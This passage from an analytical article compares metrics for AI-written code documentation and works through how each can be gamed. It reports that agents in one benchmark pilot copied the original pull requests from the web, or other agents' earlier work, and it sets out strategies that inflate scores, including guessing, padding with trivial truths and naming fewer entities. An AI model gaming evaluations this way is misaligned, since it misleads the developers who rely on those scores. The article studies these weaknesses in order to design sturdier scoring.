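If two of the three judges find a requirement with weight 3, and all three find another with weight 1, the topic containing both requirements scores (3 × ⅔ + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75. On Puppeteer, a library for controlling web browsers, CodeWiki met 74 of 82 requirements, for a weighted score of 83.0%, and DeepWiki met 60, for 64.5%. CodeWiki's lead was much smaller on average across seven repositories, at 68.8% to 64.1%.

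According to the paper, the judges receive the wiki and the rubric but not the source code. A false passage can therefore satisfy a requirement if it covers the right topic. DeepWiki's page for Codebook recommended an editor extension that nobody could install, and it would presumably have met a requirement to explain installation. A rubric can prevent this by stating the correct answer, for example "says that `fetch` returns `None` if every attempt fails". But the one requirement the paper discusses, "DeepDoc Visual Parser for complex layouts", only names a topic.

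The paper also reports a small human study in which three people compared the two systems' wikis for three repositories and preferred CodeWiki's in 7 of 9 cases. They considered both correctness and coverage but gave a single verdict, so it is unclear how much correctness counted. None of them had worked on the projects, so they might well have missed a wrong default.

Some papers define "coverage" differently. *ConvergeWriter* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied long encyclopedic articles, defines it as the percentage of paragraphs supported by documents in the knowledge base. That is close to claim precision, with the paragraph as the unit. A false docstring can therefore have full coverage in DocAgent's sense and almost none in *ConvergeWriter*'s.

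### DocAgent's scores side by side

Yang and colleagues scored each set of docstrings for completeness, helpfulness and existence ratio, so completeness can be compared with the other two. For helpfulness, GPT-4o rated the summary, the description and the parameter entries separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The existence ratio is the share of repository names mentioned in the docstrings that really exist.

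| System | Completeness | Helpfulness | Existence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B | 0.953 | 2.35 | 88.2% |
| DocAgent with GPT-4o mini | 0.934 | 3.88 | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, given only the snippet | 0.815 | 2.95 | 61.1% |
| CodeLlama-34B, given only the snippet | 0.724 | 2.16 | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, as code completion | 0.314 | 1.51 | 45.0% |

Anyone choosing by completeness would pick DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B, which is clearly worse than the GPT-4o mini version on the other two measures. The difference in completeness is small, and it reverses for classes, where GPT-4o mini scored 0.914 and CodeLlama 0.816. Because the two versions use different models, the table does not show that filling in more sections made the docstrings worse. CodeLlama-34B may follow a template well but describe code poorly.

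False documentation can also be rated as helpful. Given only the snippet, GPT-4o mini wrote docstrings that the judge rated as more helpful than those of DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B, even though 39% of the repository names in them did not exist, compared with 12% for DocAgent. The judge was instructed to analyse the code, so an obvious contradiction might have lowered a rating. But the criteria were clarity, depth and practical guidance, and a judge that sees one function cannot check whether a class mentioned in its docstring exists in another file.

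Across all five systems, though, the three scores broadly rise together. Code completion scored worst on all three, and the two versions of DocAgent had the best completeness scores and existence ratios. A better-informed system tends to do better on most measures, so completeness can be a rough guide to quality when systems differ a lot.

Completeness seems to depend little on what the writer knows. When Yang and colleagues had DocAgent document components in random order, its agents had fewer finished descriptions to draw on, and helpfulness fell from 3.88 to 3.44 with GPT-4o mini (one passage in the paper gives the higher figure as 3.69). They did not measure completeness in this experiment because they held that it depends on the structure of the code, not on the order. They therefore expected a writer with less information to fill in the same sections.

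### Filling every section

The surest way to raise completeness is to write something under every required heading. This improves the document when the writer knows what belongs there, but a guess earns the same credit. A writer who is unsure what `fetch` returns would score 2 of 3 by leaving out the "Returns" section and 3 of 3 by guessing that it returns a status code.

A writer can also fill the sections without risking a false claim, by turning the names into sentences:

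```python
"""Fetches.

Args:
    url: The URL.
    retries: The retries.

Returns:
    The result.
"""
```

This docstring has full section coverage, and every line is either true or too vague to refute. A programmer who can read the signature learns almost nothing from it. It is probably still better than the original because it avoids the four false claims, and the original's section coverage is no higher.

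DocAgent's results are consistent with some entries being empty in this way. The judge's instructions distinguish useful parameter descriptions from those "just echoing names". Both DocAgent versions included over 93% of the required sections, but their parameter entries scored only 2.71 and 2.00 out of 5. Summaries from the GPT-4o mini version scored 4.32. But an entry can also score low because it leaves out a type or a permitted range, and the paper doesn't report how many entries only repeated a name.

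### Padding for a judge

A long document touches on more topics and looks more thorough, which may impress a judge that cannot check it. Results from Ji and colleagues give this some support. They had Qwen3-14B write articles on 60 topics using five methods, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rated them from 0 to 5. The table shows three of the methods. The overall rating is the average of relevance, depth, breadth and novelty.

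| Method | Average length in words | Supported paragraphs | Relevance | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Stage RAG | 54,745 | 7.1% | 3.77 | 4.39 | 4.09 |
| OmniThink | 27,377 | 53.9% | 4.43 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| ConvergeWriter | 25,914 | 80.1% | 4.93 | 4.97 | 4.77 |

(The paper prints 4.14 for Two-Stage RAG, but its four ratings average 4.09.)

Two-Stage RAG writes an outline and then expands each section. Its articles were twice as long as OmniThink's and far less well supported, but the judge rated them higher overall. They scored lower on relevance but higher on depth, breadth and novelty.

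Length alone can't explain the ratings, because the highest-rated articles were also the shortest of these three. The result also depended on which model wrote the articles. When Qwen3-32B wrote them, the Two-Stage RAG articles grew to about 68,500 words, and only 2.1% of their paragraphs were supported. This time the same judge ranked them last of the five methods, as did a second judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash. Padding may therefore help with some judges and some texts, but not reliably. An unsupported paragraph may still be true, because the check compared each paragraph with only the two most similar documents.

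Padding can also harm a document even when it is true. Liu and colleagues, who built DoGBench, worried that their scoring was too lenient towards prose that reads well but tells the reader little. When they asked a judge model in general terms to identify such prose, it flagged 3.2% of the agents' patches. When they instead listed specific patterns, including redundant paraphrases, unnecessary explanations and too many bullet points, and asked for patches with at least two of them, it flagged 7.6%.

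The small change in wording more than doubled the measured rate. Liu and colleagues take this increase as a sign that judges may miss empty prose when they score a document. That seems likely, but the two prompts also define the problem differently. The second list includes habits of style, such as heavy use of dashes, that can occur in an informative page. Without human labels, we cannot tell whether the judge missed more than half of the bad patches with the general prompt or flagged some good ones with the specific prompt.

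In principle, padding is less likely to raise Ragas' relevance score than to raise a general rating. Extra material should lead the model to generate questions the user did not ask, which lowers the average similarity to the user's question.

### Mentioning fewer names

The existence ratio counts only the names that a document mentions, so a writer can keep it high by mentioning few. Suppose a model wrongly writes that `fetch` passes its requests to a class called `RetryManager`. The ratio falls because no such class exists. If the model instead writes "a separate component manages the retries", the claim is just as false, but the ratio doesn't fall because there is no name to look up.

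The ratio also doesn't measure how much useful detail a document contains. DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B produced nearly twice as many correct references as the GPT-4o mini version, but its ratio was lower because it also produced about 71 wrong ones instead of 13. Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong reference does. Nothing in the paper suggests that either model avoided names to score well.

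### Diluting errors with trivial truths

Even claim precision, which does depend on truth, goes up if a writer adds statements that are too obvious to be wrong. Someone could extend the `fetch` docstring with these seven:

- `fetch` is a function
- it is written in Python
- it has parameters
- one of them is `url`
- another is `retries`
- it contains a loop
- it calls `get`

Adding seven trivial truths to the docstring raises its claim precision from 2 of 7 (29%) to 9 of 14 (64%), though it still has the same five unsupported claims. With *t* trivial truths, claim precision is (2 + *t*) ÷ (7 + *t*). Reaching 90% would take 43 trivial truths, which would be absurd in a docstring but not in a wiki with hundreds of sentences.

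Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that prompting a model to repeat an obvious fact can be enough to inflate its FActScore, which measures the precision of claims in biographies. They asked GPT-3.5 for something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words. It wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a squad and plays in a league, so one easily verified fact was counted three times.

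They also fine-tuned two models to write in this way. One style consisted of uninformative statements, and the other repeated easy facts and listed alternatives for uncertain ones. Core, their proposed method, removes such claims before scoring.

| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
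| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, produced uninformative biographies that scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. Uninformative text also raises the score less when there are fewer errors to dilute. On geographical topics, Mistral's normal texts already scored 79.9%, and uninformative ones reached 86.7%.

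Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues is closer to the `fetch` example. They took ordinary biographies and had a model falsify each supported fact with a probability of one half. They then appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough of this filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals, even though the originals were more accurate and more informative.

Core works by choosing which claims to count. It gives each claim *c* the weight

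*w*(*c*) = −log P(*c* | what is true of any such subject).

A statement that holds for every person, such as "he exists", has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. A statement with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3, using natural logarithms. Core then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as large as possible. It leaves out claims that follow from what is true of any person. With Core, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the clean ones.

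Core would probably drop five of the seven statements added to the `fetch` docstring. Two are true of every function in a Python project, and three follow from what the docstring already states about `url` and `retries`. "It contains a loop" and "it calls `get`" could stay, because neither is true of every function and nothing else in the docstring implies them. They may be informative in this statistical sense, but they are no use to a caller. With them included, claim precision would be 4 of 9, or 44%, still well above the original 29%.

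### Ignoring falsehood and rewarding it

A completeness score that doesn't measure accuracy gives a false docstring the same mark as a true one. This doesn't make the docstrings less accurate if nobody uses the score to shape them. The danger is greater when developers train a model on the score, use it to choose between drafts, or make it a condition for accepting a change, because they then reward guessing and padding.

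Core shows that FActScore can be exploited, but not how readily ordinary training would lead models to exploit it. The researchers invented the two styles, wrote examples for five people by hand, and trained the models to imitate texts made from them. The models did not learn the styles through training to raise their FActScore.

There seems to be no published experiment that trains or selects documentation by section coverage or answer relevance and then counts the false claims. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes several systems that use reinforcement learning to generate code summaries and comments, so the technique is established. In other fields, when developers optimize hard against an imperfect score, the score can keep rising after real quality starts to fall. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which training for factuality conflicted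 with completeness and relevance. Training for completeness could conflict with factuality in the same way, but this is only an analogy.

DocAgent's Verifier may be the closest case in a working documentation system. It can reject a draft as incomplete but does not check whether the draft is true, so a Writer that lacks a fact could pass by guessing. But the Verifier can also request more research, which makes guessing less necessary, and DocAgent had the highest existence ratios in the test. Nobody has compared its drafts before and after the Verifier's review.

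Some teams already use coverage as a condition for accepting code. CodeRabbit's *Pre-Merge Checks* describes a commercial review tool that measures docstring coverage among the functions a proposed change touches, with a default threshold of 80%. A change that falls short normally gets only a warning, but a team can set the check to block the change until someone fixes the problem or overrides it. Developers can pass the check quickly by having the tool write the missing docstrings. According to CodeRabbit's *Generate docstrings*, they can request this with a one-line comment, and it typically takes 30 to 60 seconds.

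The company tells reviewers to check that the generated parameter descriptions, return values and error conditions match the code. It says most of the docstrings need little adjustment but gives no error rate. Catching errors is therefore left to the reviewers, and the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested recognized only about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. A docstring with four false claims would raise coverage as much as a correct one.

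An experiment could separate the effects with fairly little effort. Researchers could have one model write ten docstrings for each of several hundred functions. For each function, they would put the highest-scoring docstring in one set and a randomly chosen one in another, then count the contradicted claims in each set. Selecting by completeness might change little, because DocAgent already scored about 0.95 on that measure and many drafts would tie. A judge's rating has more room to improve, so it might also be more open to exploitation. The researchers would need to report errors per claim as well as per docstring, since the highest-scoring docstrings would probably be longer.

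### What coverage scores catch

Missing documentation is a common problem, but a truth check cannot detect it because a project with no documentation contains no false claims. Yang and colleagues examined 164 popular Python repositories created in 2025 and found that only 27% of the functions, classes and methods had any documentation. In 62% of the repositories, the average docstring was no more than 30 words long.

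Omissions are also common in text that agents write. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, 45.5% of the patches had gaps that would stop readers from completing their task, and these gaps were more common than technical inaccuracies. Of all the patches, 32.5% left out a core concept or part of the reference information, and 21.0% left out a prerequisite, such as a permission or a software version.

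One patch for the Python library Strawberry GraphQL correctly explained how to select an older version of Apollo Federation, a system for combining data services. It omitted the reason to do so, which is to upgrade Strawberry while staying compatible with an older Apollo Router or Gateway. Checking each claim in the patch would not reveal this omission, but a rubric that requires the setting's purpose would.

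A coverage score catches more omissions when its requirements are more specific. If the `fetch` docstring were cut down to its two supported claims, it would have no summary, and its section coverage would fall to 2 of 3. Adding a one-line summary would restore the full score without telling callers about `None`. A rubric that requires the docstring to explain what happens when every attempt fails would catch that omission. But a judge without the code would accept the original docstring's false sentence about `ConnectionError` as the explanation.

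## Which scoring rules make a false claim costly?

The simplest remedy is to publish both claim precision and coverage, because precision doesn't measure omissions and coverage doesn't measure errors. Readers would then see that the `fetch` docstring has full section coverage but a claim precision of 29%, which should make them suspicious.

*VeriGraph* shows that a model can score high on precision while doing poorly on the task overall. When the researchers skipped the training stage in which the model imitates complete solutions, it learned to tie its statements to computed values but not to solve the problems. Its grounding rate (the supported share of the claims it made) rose from 87.6% to 95.0%, the highest in the experiment, while its overall task score fell from 73.7 to 37.8.

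When one document is more precise and another covers more, two separate scores don't show which is better. Developers who train a model or rank several systems usually want a single score.

### F1 at K

Wei and colleagues introduced a combined score for long answers, F1 at K, in 2024. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer to an open question should contain, so the score uses a target number of true claims, *K*, instead of a list. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopt this score. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, claim precision is *S* ÷ *T*, and

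recall at *K* = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*.

F1 at *K* is the harmonic mean of the two. When a document has fewer than *K* supported claims, it simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*). Each false claim adds one to *T* and so lowers the score. If *K* is 5, the `fetch` docstring scores 4/12, or 0.33, and the version with only the two supported claims scores 4/7, or 0.57.

A missing claim also lowers the score, so guessing can still raise the expected score. Suppose the writer of the two-claim version guesses at a third claim. If the claim is true, the score rises to 6/8 (0.75), and if it is false, the score falls to 4/8 (0.50). The guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 29% chance of being right. In general, while a document has fewer than *K* supported claims, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so the lowest-scoring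 documents have the most to gain from guessing.

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the set of models moved F1 at *K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

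### From a number of facts to a list

Any true claim counts towards *K*, because *K* is only a number. If we add the seven trivial truths from the previous section, such as "`fetch` is a function", the false docstring has nine supported claims out of 14. Its F1 at 5 is then 0.78, compared with 0.57 for the short, true version.

A list of required facts makes it harder to raise a score by adding trivial truths, and such a list is often feasible for software. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets *K* to the number of claims that the input requires the text to include. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall against a set of facts extracted from retrieved documents. For `fetch`, the list might have five entries: what `url` is, that there are three attempts, that there is no wait between them, that the function returns the first successful body, and that it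 otherwise returns `None`. Adding trivial truths would still raise precision but not recall.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) closes this second gap with a score called FORK. A model splits the text into sentences and matches each one to the rubric items it helps to satisfy. Each item is worth one credit, which is split among its matching sentences, so repeating a point adds little credit. A sentence counts towards precision only if its total credit reaches a threshold and it is factually correct. FORK combines precision with rubric coverage in a weighted harmonic mean.

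The table applies each rule to three versions of the docstring, using equal weights and the five facts above. It assumes that FORK's grader marks both supported claims as necessary and all the trivial ones as unnecessary.

| Rule | Original | With seven trivial truths | Only the two supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| F1 at 5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| F1 with a list of five facts | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
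| FORK | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Only FORK lowers the score for padding. Its drawback for documentation is that an unnecessary sentence gets no credit whether it is true or false, so a correct warning that the rubric's writer did not think of lowers the score as much as an invented parameter does.

### What models learn from these scores

The evidence on training with such scores comes from other fields. Ryu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions. When they rewarded rubric coverage alone, the answers became more complete but also longer and less accurate, and a judge, GPT-5.4, preferred them to the untrained model's answers in 10.6% of comparisons. With FORK as the reward, coverage stayed about the same and the preference rate rose to 68.0%. On a separate test, HealthBench, the rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The judge did not use the rubric for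 these comparisons, so the gain extends beyond the measure used in training.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models rewarded only for precision learn to write short answers with little detail. Rewarding the number of true claims as well encourages digressions. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one model in their early experiments wrote that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third term to the reward, which compares the answer's overall quality and relevance with a reference answer's.

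Amatya and colleagues retrained this method and four others on one small Llama model. For every method, about two fifths of the long answers contained claims that were true but irrelevant. The reward from Chen and colleagues rose with the number of such claims, and its relevance term contributed too little to prevent this. Amatya and colleagues used only a tenth of the original training steps, so their run is not a full test of the method.

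One of the other methods produced a model that answered almost everything in a few words. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average. They had the highest precision of any model's, at 0.37, but the lowest F1 at K. A recall term therefore penalizes saying very little, even if it doesn't prevent padding and guessing.

### How DoGBench scores a patch

Liu and colleagues score each documentation patch against a rubric written for that task, averaging about 16 criteria. The criteria specify what the patch has to say, so a false passage can't pass just by being on topic. For a change that lets a Helm settings file contain several YAML documents, for example, one criterion could check that the patch says later values take precedence.

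There are three types of criteria:

- A *requirement* always applies, and the patch either passes or fails.
- A *conditional criterion* works the same way but counts only if the patch meets its condition.
- A *guardrail* forbids something, such as an invented command or an unsafe recovery step. Respecting it earns nothing, and violating it costs a point.

The score is

100 × (criteria passed − guardrails violated) ÷ requirements and conditional criteria that apply,

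with a minimum of 0. Each criterion also has a priority from P0 to P3. P0 is for defects serious enough to block a patch on their own, such as materially misstating the product's behaviour or leaving out information that readers need for their main task. A patch with a P0 failure can't score more than 60.

A patch that fails 2 of 10 criteria and violates one guardrail scores 70, or 60 if any of these three defects is critical.

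A false claim doesn't always score lower than silence under these rules. If the `fetch` docstring is required to mention the `None`, a docstring that lists a `ConnectionError` instead fails, but so does one that leaves the behavior out. A writer who doesn't know the answer therefore loses nothing by guessing. If a guardrail also forbids the false claim, a right guess gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

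The cap is also fairly lenient. A patch that misstates the product's behaviour can still score 60, above the average for any of the seven agents. The cap has no effect on scores below 60. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch for Jujutsu failed two critical criteria and scored 44.4, the same as it would have if both criteria had been minor. Liu and colleagues chose the limit as a policy and did not derive it from maintainers' decisions or editing time.

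### Patches and abstentions

DoGBench also includes tasks where the right response is to change nothing. An agent's final score combines the average quality of its patches, *D*, with the share of these tasks on which it correctly abstained, *N*:

score = 2 × *D* × *N* ÷ (*D* + *N*)

The score is a harmonic mean, so an agent that always edits or never edits scores 0. The table shows results on the 117 held-out tasks, of which 82 needed a patch and 35 did not. An agent received 0 on a task if it failed to deliver a needed patch.

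| Model | Patch quality | Correct abstention | Patches without a critical failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.1 | 77.1 | 26.8% | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 48.6 | 39.0% | 46.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.1 | 82.9 | 23.2% | 44.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.6 | 60.0 | 24.4% | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 85.7 | 24.4% | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.8 | 57.1 | 20.7% | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 36.6% | 34.0 |

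GPT-5.5 wrote the second-best patches but ranked last because it edited the documentation in 25 of the 35 cases that needed no edit. Qwen3.8 Max ranked first with the fourth-best patches. An unnecessary edit wastes maintainers' time and clutters the documentation, but every sentence in it may be true, so the ranking is a poor guide to which agent writes the fewest false claims.

The order of the top agents could also easily have been different. Each agent attempted each task once, and one more correct abstention would have put GPT-5.6 Sol in first place with a score of about 47.5.

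For someone who wants to publish patches without review, the share of cases in which an agent delivers a patch with no critical failure is more useful than the final score, because good work elsewhere in a patch can't make up for a critical failure. The best agent delivered such a patch in only 39% of the cases that needed one. This measure doesn't separate critical false claims from critical omissions.

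### Checks on the judge and the test

A language model decides whether each patch passes each criterion. Liu and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human reference on 330 criteria from 20 tasks and found that 310 (93.9%) matched. One of the paper's authors settled disagreements in the human reference after the review, so this figure does not measure agreement with an independent, blinded reviewer. The 20 mismatches average one per patch. Each patch has about 16 criteria, so one wrong verdict moves the score by about six points, and possibly more if it triggers or lifts the cap. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the model accepted a false statement, which would be the most relevant figure here.

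The rubrics also need checking, since models wrote them. Of 242 criteria that project maintainers had independently approved, the rubrics covered 220 (90.9%), conflicted with 5 and missed 17. A false claim about something the rubric misses might go unpenalized, unless a general guardrail against invented content catches it. The judge also compares commands and examples with the available evidence instead of running them all, so it could pass a command that looks right but fails when a reader runs it.

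An agent can also score well by copying an existing answer, which reveals little about how it documents a new feature. All the tasks come from public projects, so the original documentation is online. In a pilot with web access, agents retrieved the original pull request, including its documentation, in 26 of 85 runs (31%). An audit of an earlier version found the same share, even though the researchers had disguised the repositories. In another 6% of runs, agents copied from other agents' earlier work on the same machine. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the final test in separate environments without internet access, and found no confirmed copying.

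### Scoring documentation by its usefulness

Before settling on rubrics, Liu and colleagues tried generating questions and checking whether a model could answer them from the documentation. They dropped this method because the questions were often too broad or about technical details readers did not need.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, built a benchmark on the same idea, SWD-Bench. It draws on 4,170 pull requests from 12 well-known Python repositories. For each one, a model reads a description of a feature and has three tasks:

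1. Decide whether the repository has the feature.
2. Name the files that implement it.
3. Fill in technical details missing from the description, such as parameters.

The model receives only the passages of documentation that best match the question, up to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). Wang and colleagues used 480 of the entries for their tests. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the largest allowance. Guessing would score about 50% in the first column of figures.

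| Documentation | Feature present or not (balanced accuracy) | Files (F1) | Details filled in exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 31.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepWiki | 56.1% | 57.3% | 26.4% |
| AutoDoc | 60.8% | 64.7% | 27.1% |
| DocAgent | 63.1% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Written by people | 63.0% | 68.2% | 28.1% |
| RepoAgent | 69.5% | 71.1% | 30.1% |

This method can expose vague documentation that a judge would accept. In one example from the code checker Pylint, a judge model gave two documents full marks. The answering model filled in all four missing details when given RepoAgent's document, but none when given the other. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often judges fail in this way.

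They also gave the documentation to SWE-Agent, which fixes bugs. It solved 43.9% of 57 issues without generated documentation and 52.6% with RepoAgent's. The four generators ranked in roughly the same order as in the question test, but the best and worst differed by only three issues.

False claims can lower these scores but often don't. The file task is the clearest case, because each passage comes with the path of the file it describes. The original `fetch` docstring would lead a model to the right file despite its four false claims. This may also partly explain why DeepWiki, which describes whole modules, did worst on this task.

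In the third task, a wrong detail and a missing one both score zero. A gap in the documentation is slightly better than a false statement, because Gemini filled in 19.7% of the details correctly without any documentation. If Gemini trusts what it reads, a documentation writer gains by guessing whenever the guess has more than about a 20% chance of being right.

A false claim does not lower the score if no question tests it. The 480 entries cover about 40 features per repository, while a large project's documentation can make thousands of claims. The questions also come from features that developers built, either before or after the documented version, so the invented `timeout` might affect the score only if someone later added one.

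### What each rule leaves open

| What the writer does | F1 at K | FORK | DoGBench | SWD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes very little | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Guesses instead of leaving a gap | Pays if the chance of being right is more than half the current score | Similar to F1 at K | Free, unless a guardrail forbids the wrong answer | Pays above a chance of about 20% when details are missing |
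| Adds trivial truths | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Earns nothing and usually costs nothing | Earns nothing |
| Adds a false claim outside the rubric or questions | Lowers the score | Lowers it as much as an irrelevant truth would | Usually free | Free |

F1 at K and FORK count every claim or sentence, so an error anywhere can lower the score. DoGBench and SWD-Bench check only what their questions cover, but they resist padding better than F1 at K. A combined rule could check every claim, measure recall against a list of required facts, and report critical errors separately so that averaging doesn't hide them.

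A scoring rule can discourage guessing by deducting more for a false claim than it awards for a true one. If a true claim earns one point, an omission earns none and a false claim loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. The deduction could also depend on the harm, so that a false statement that a function raises `ConnectionError` loses more points than a wrong guess about the nightly sync job.
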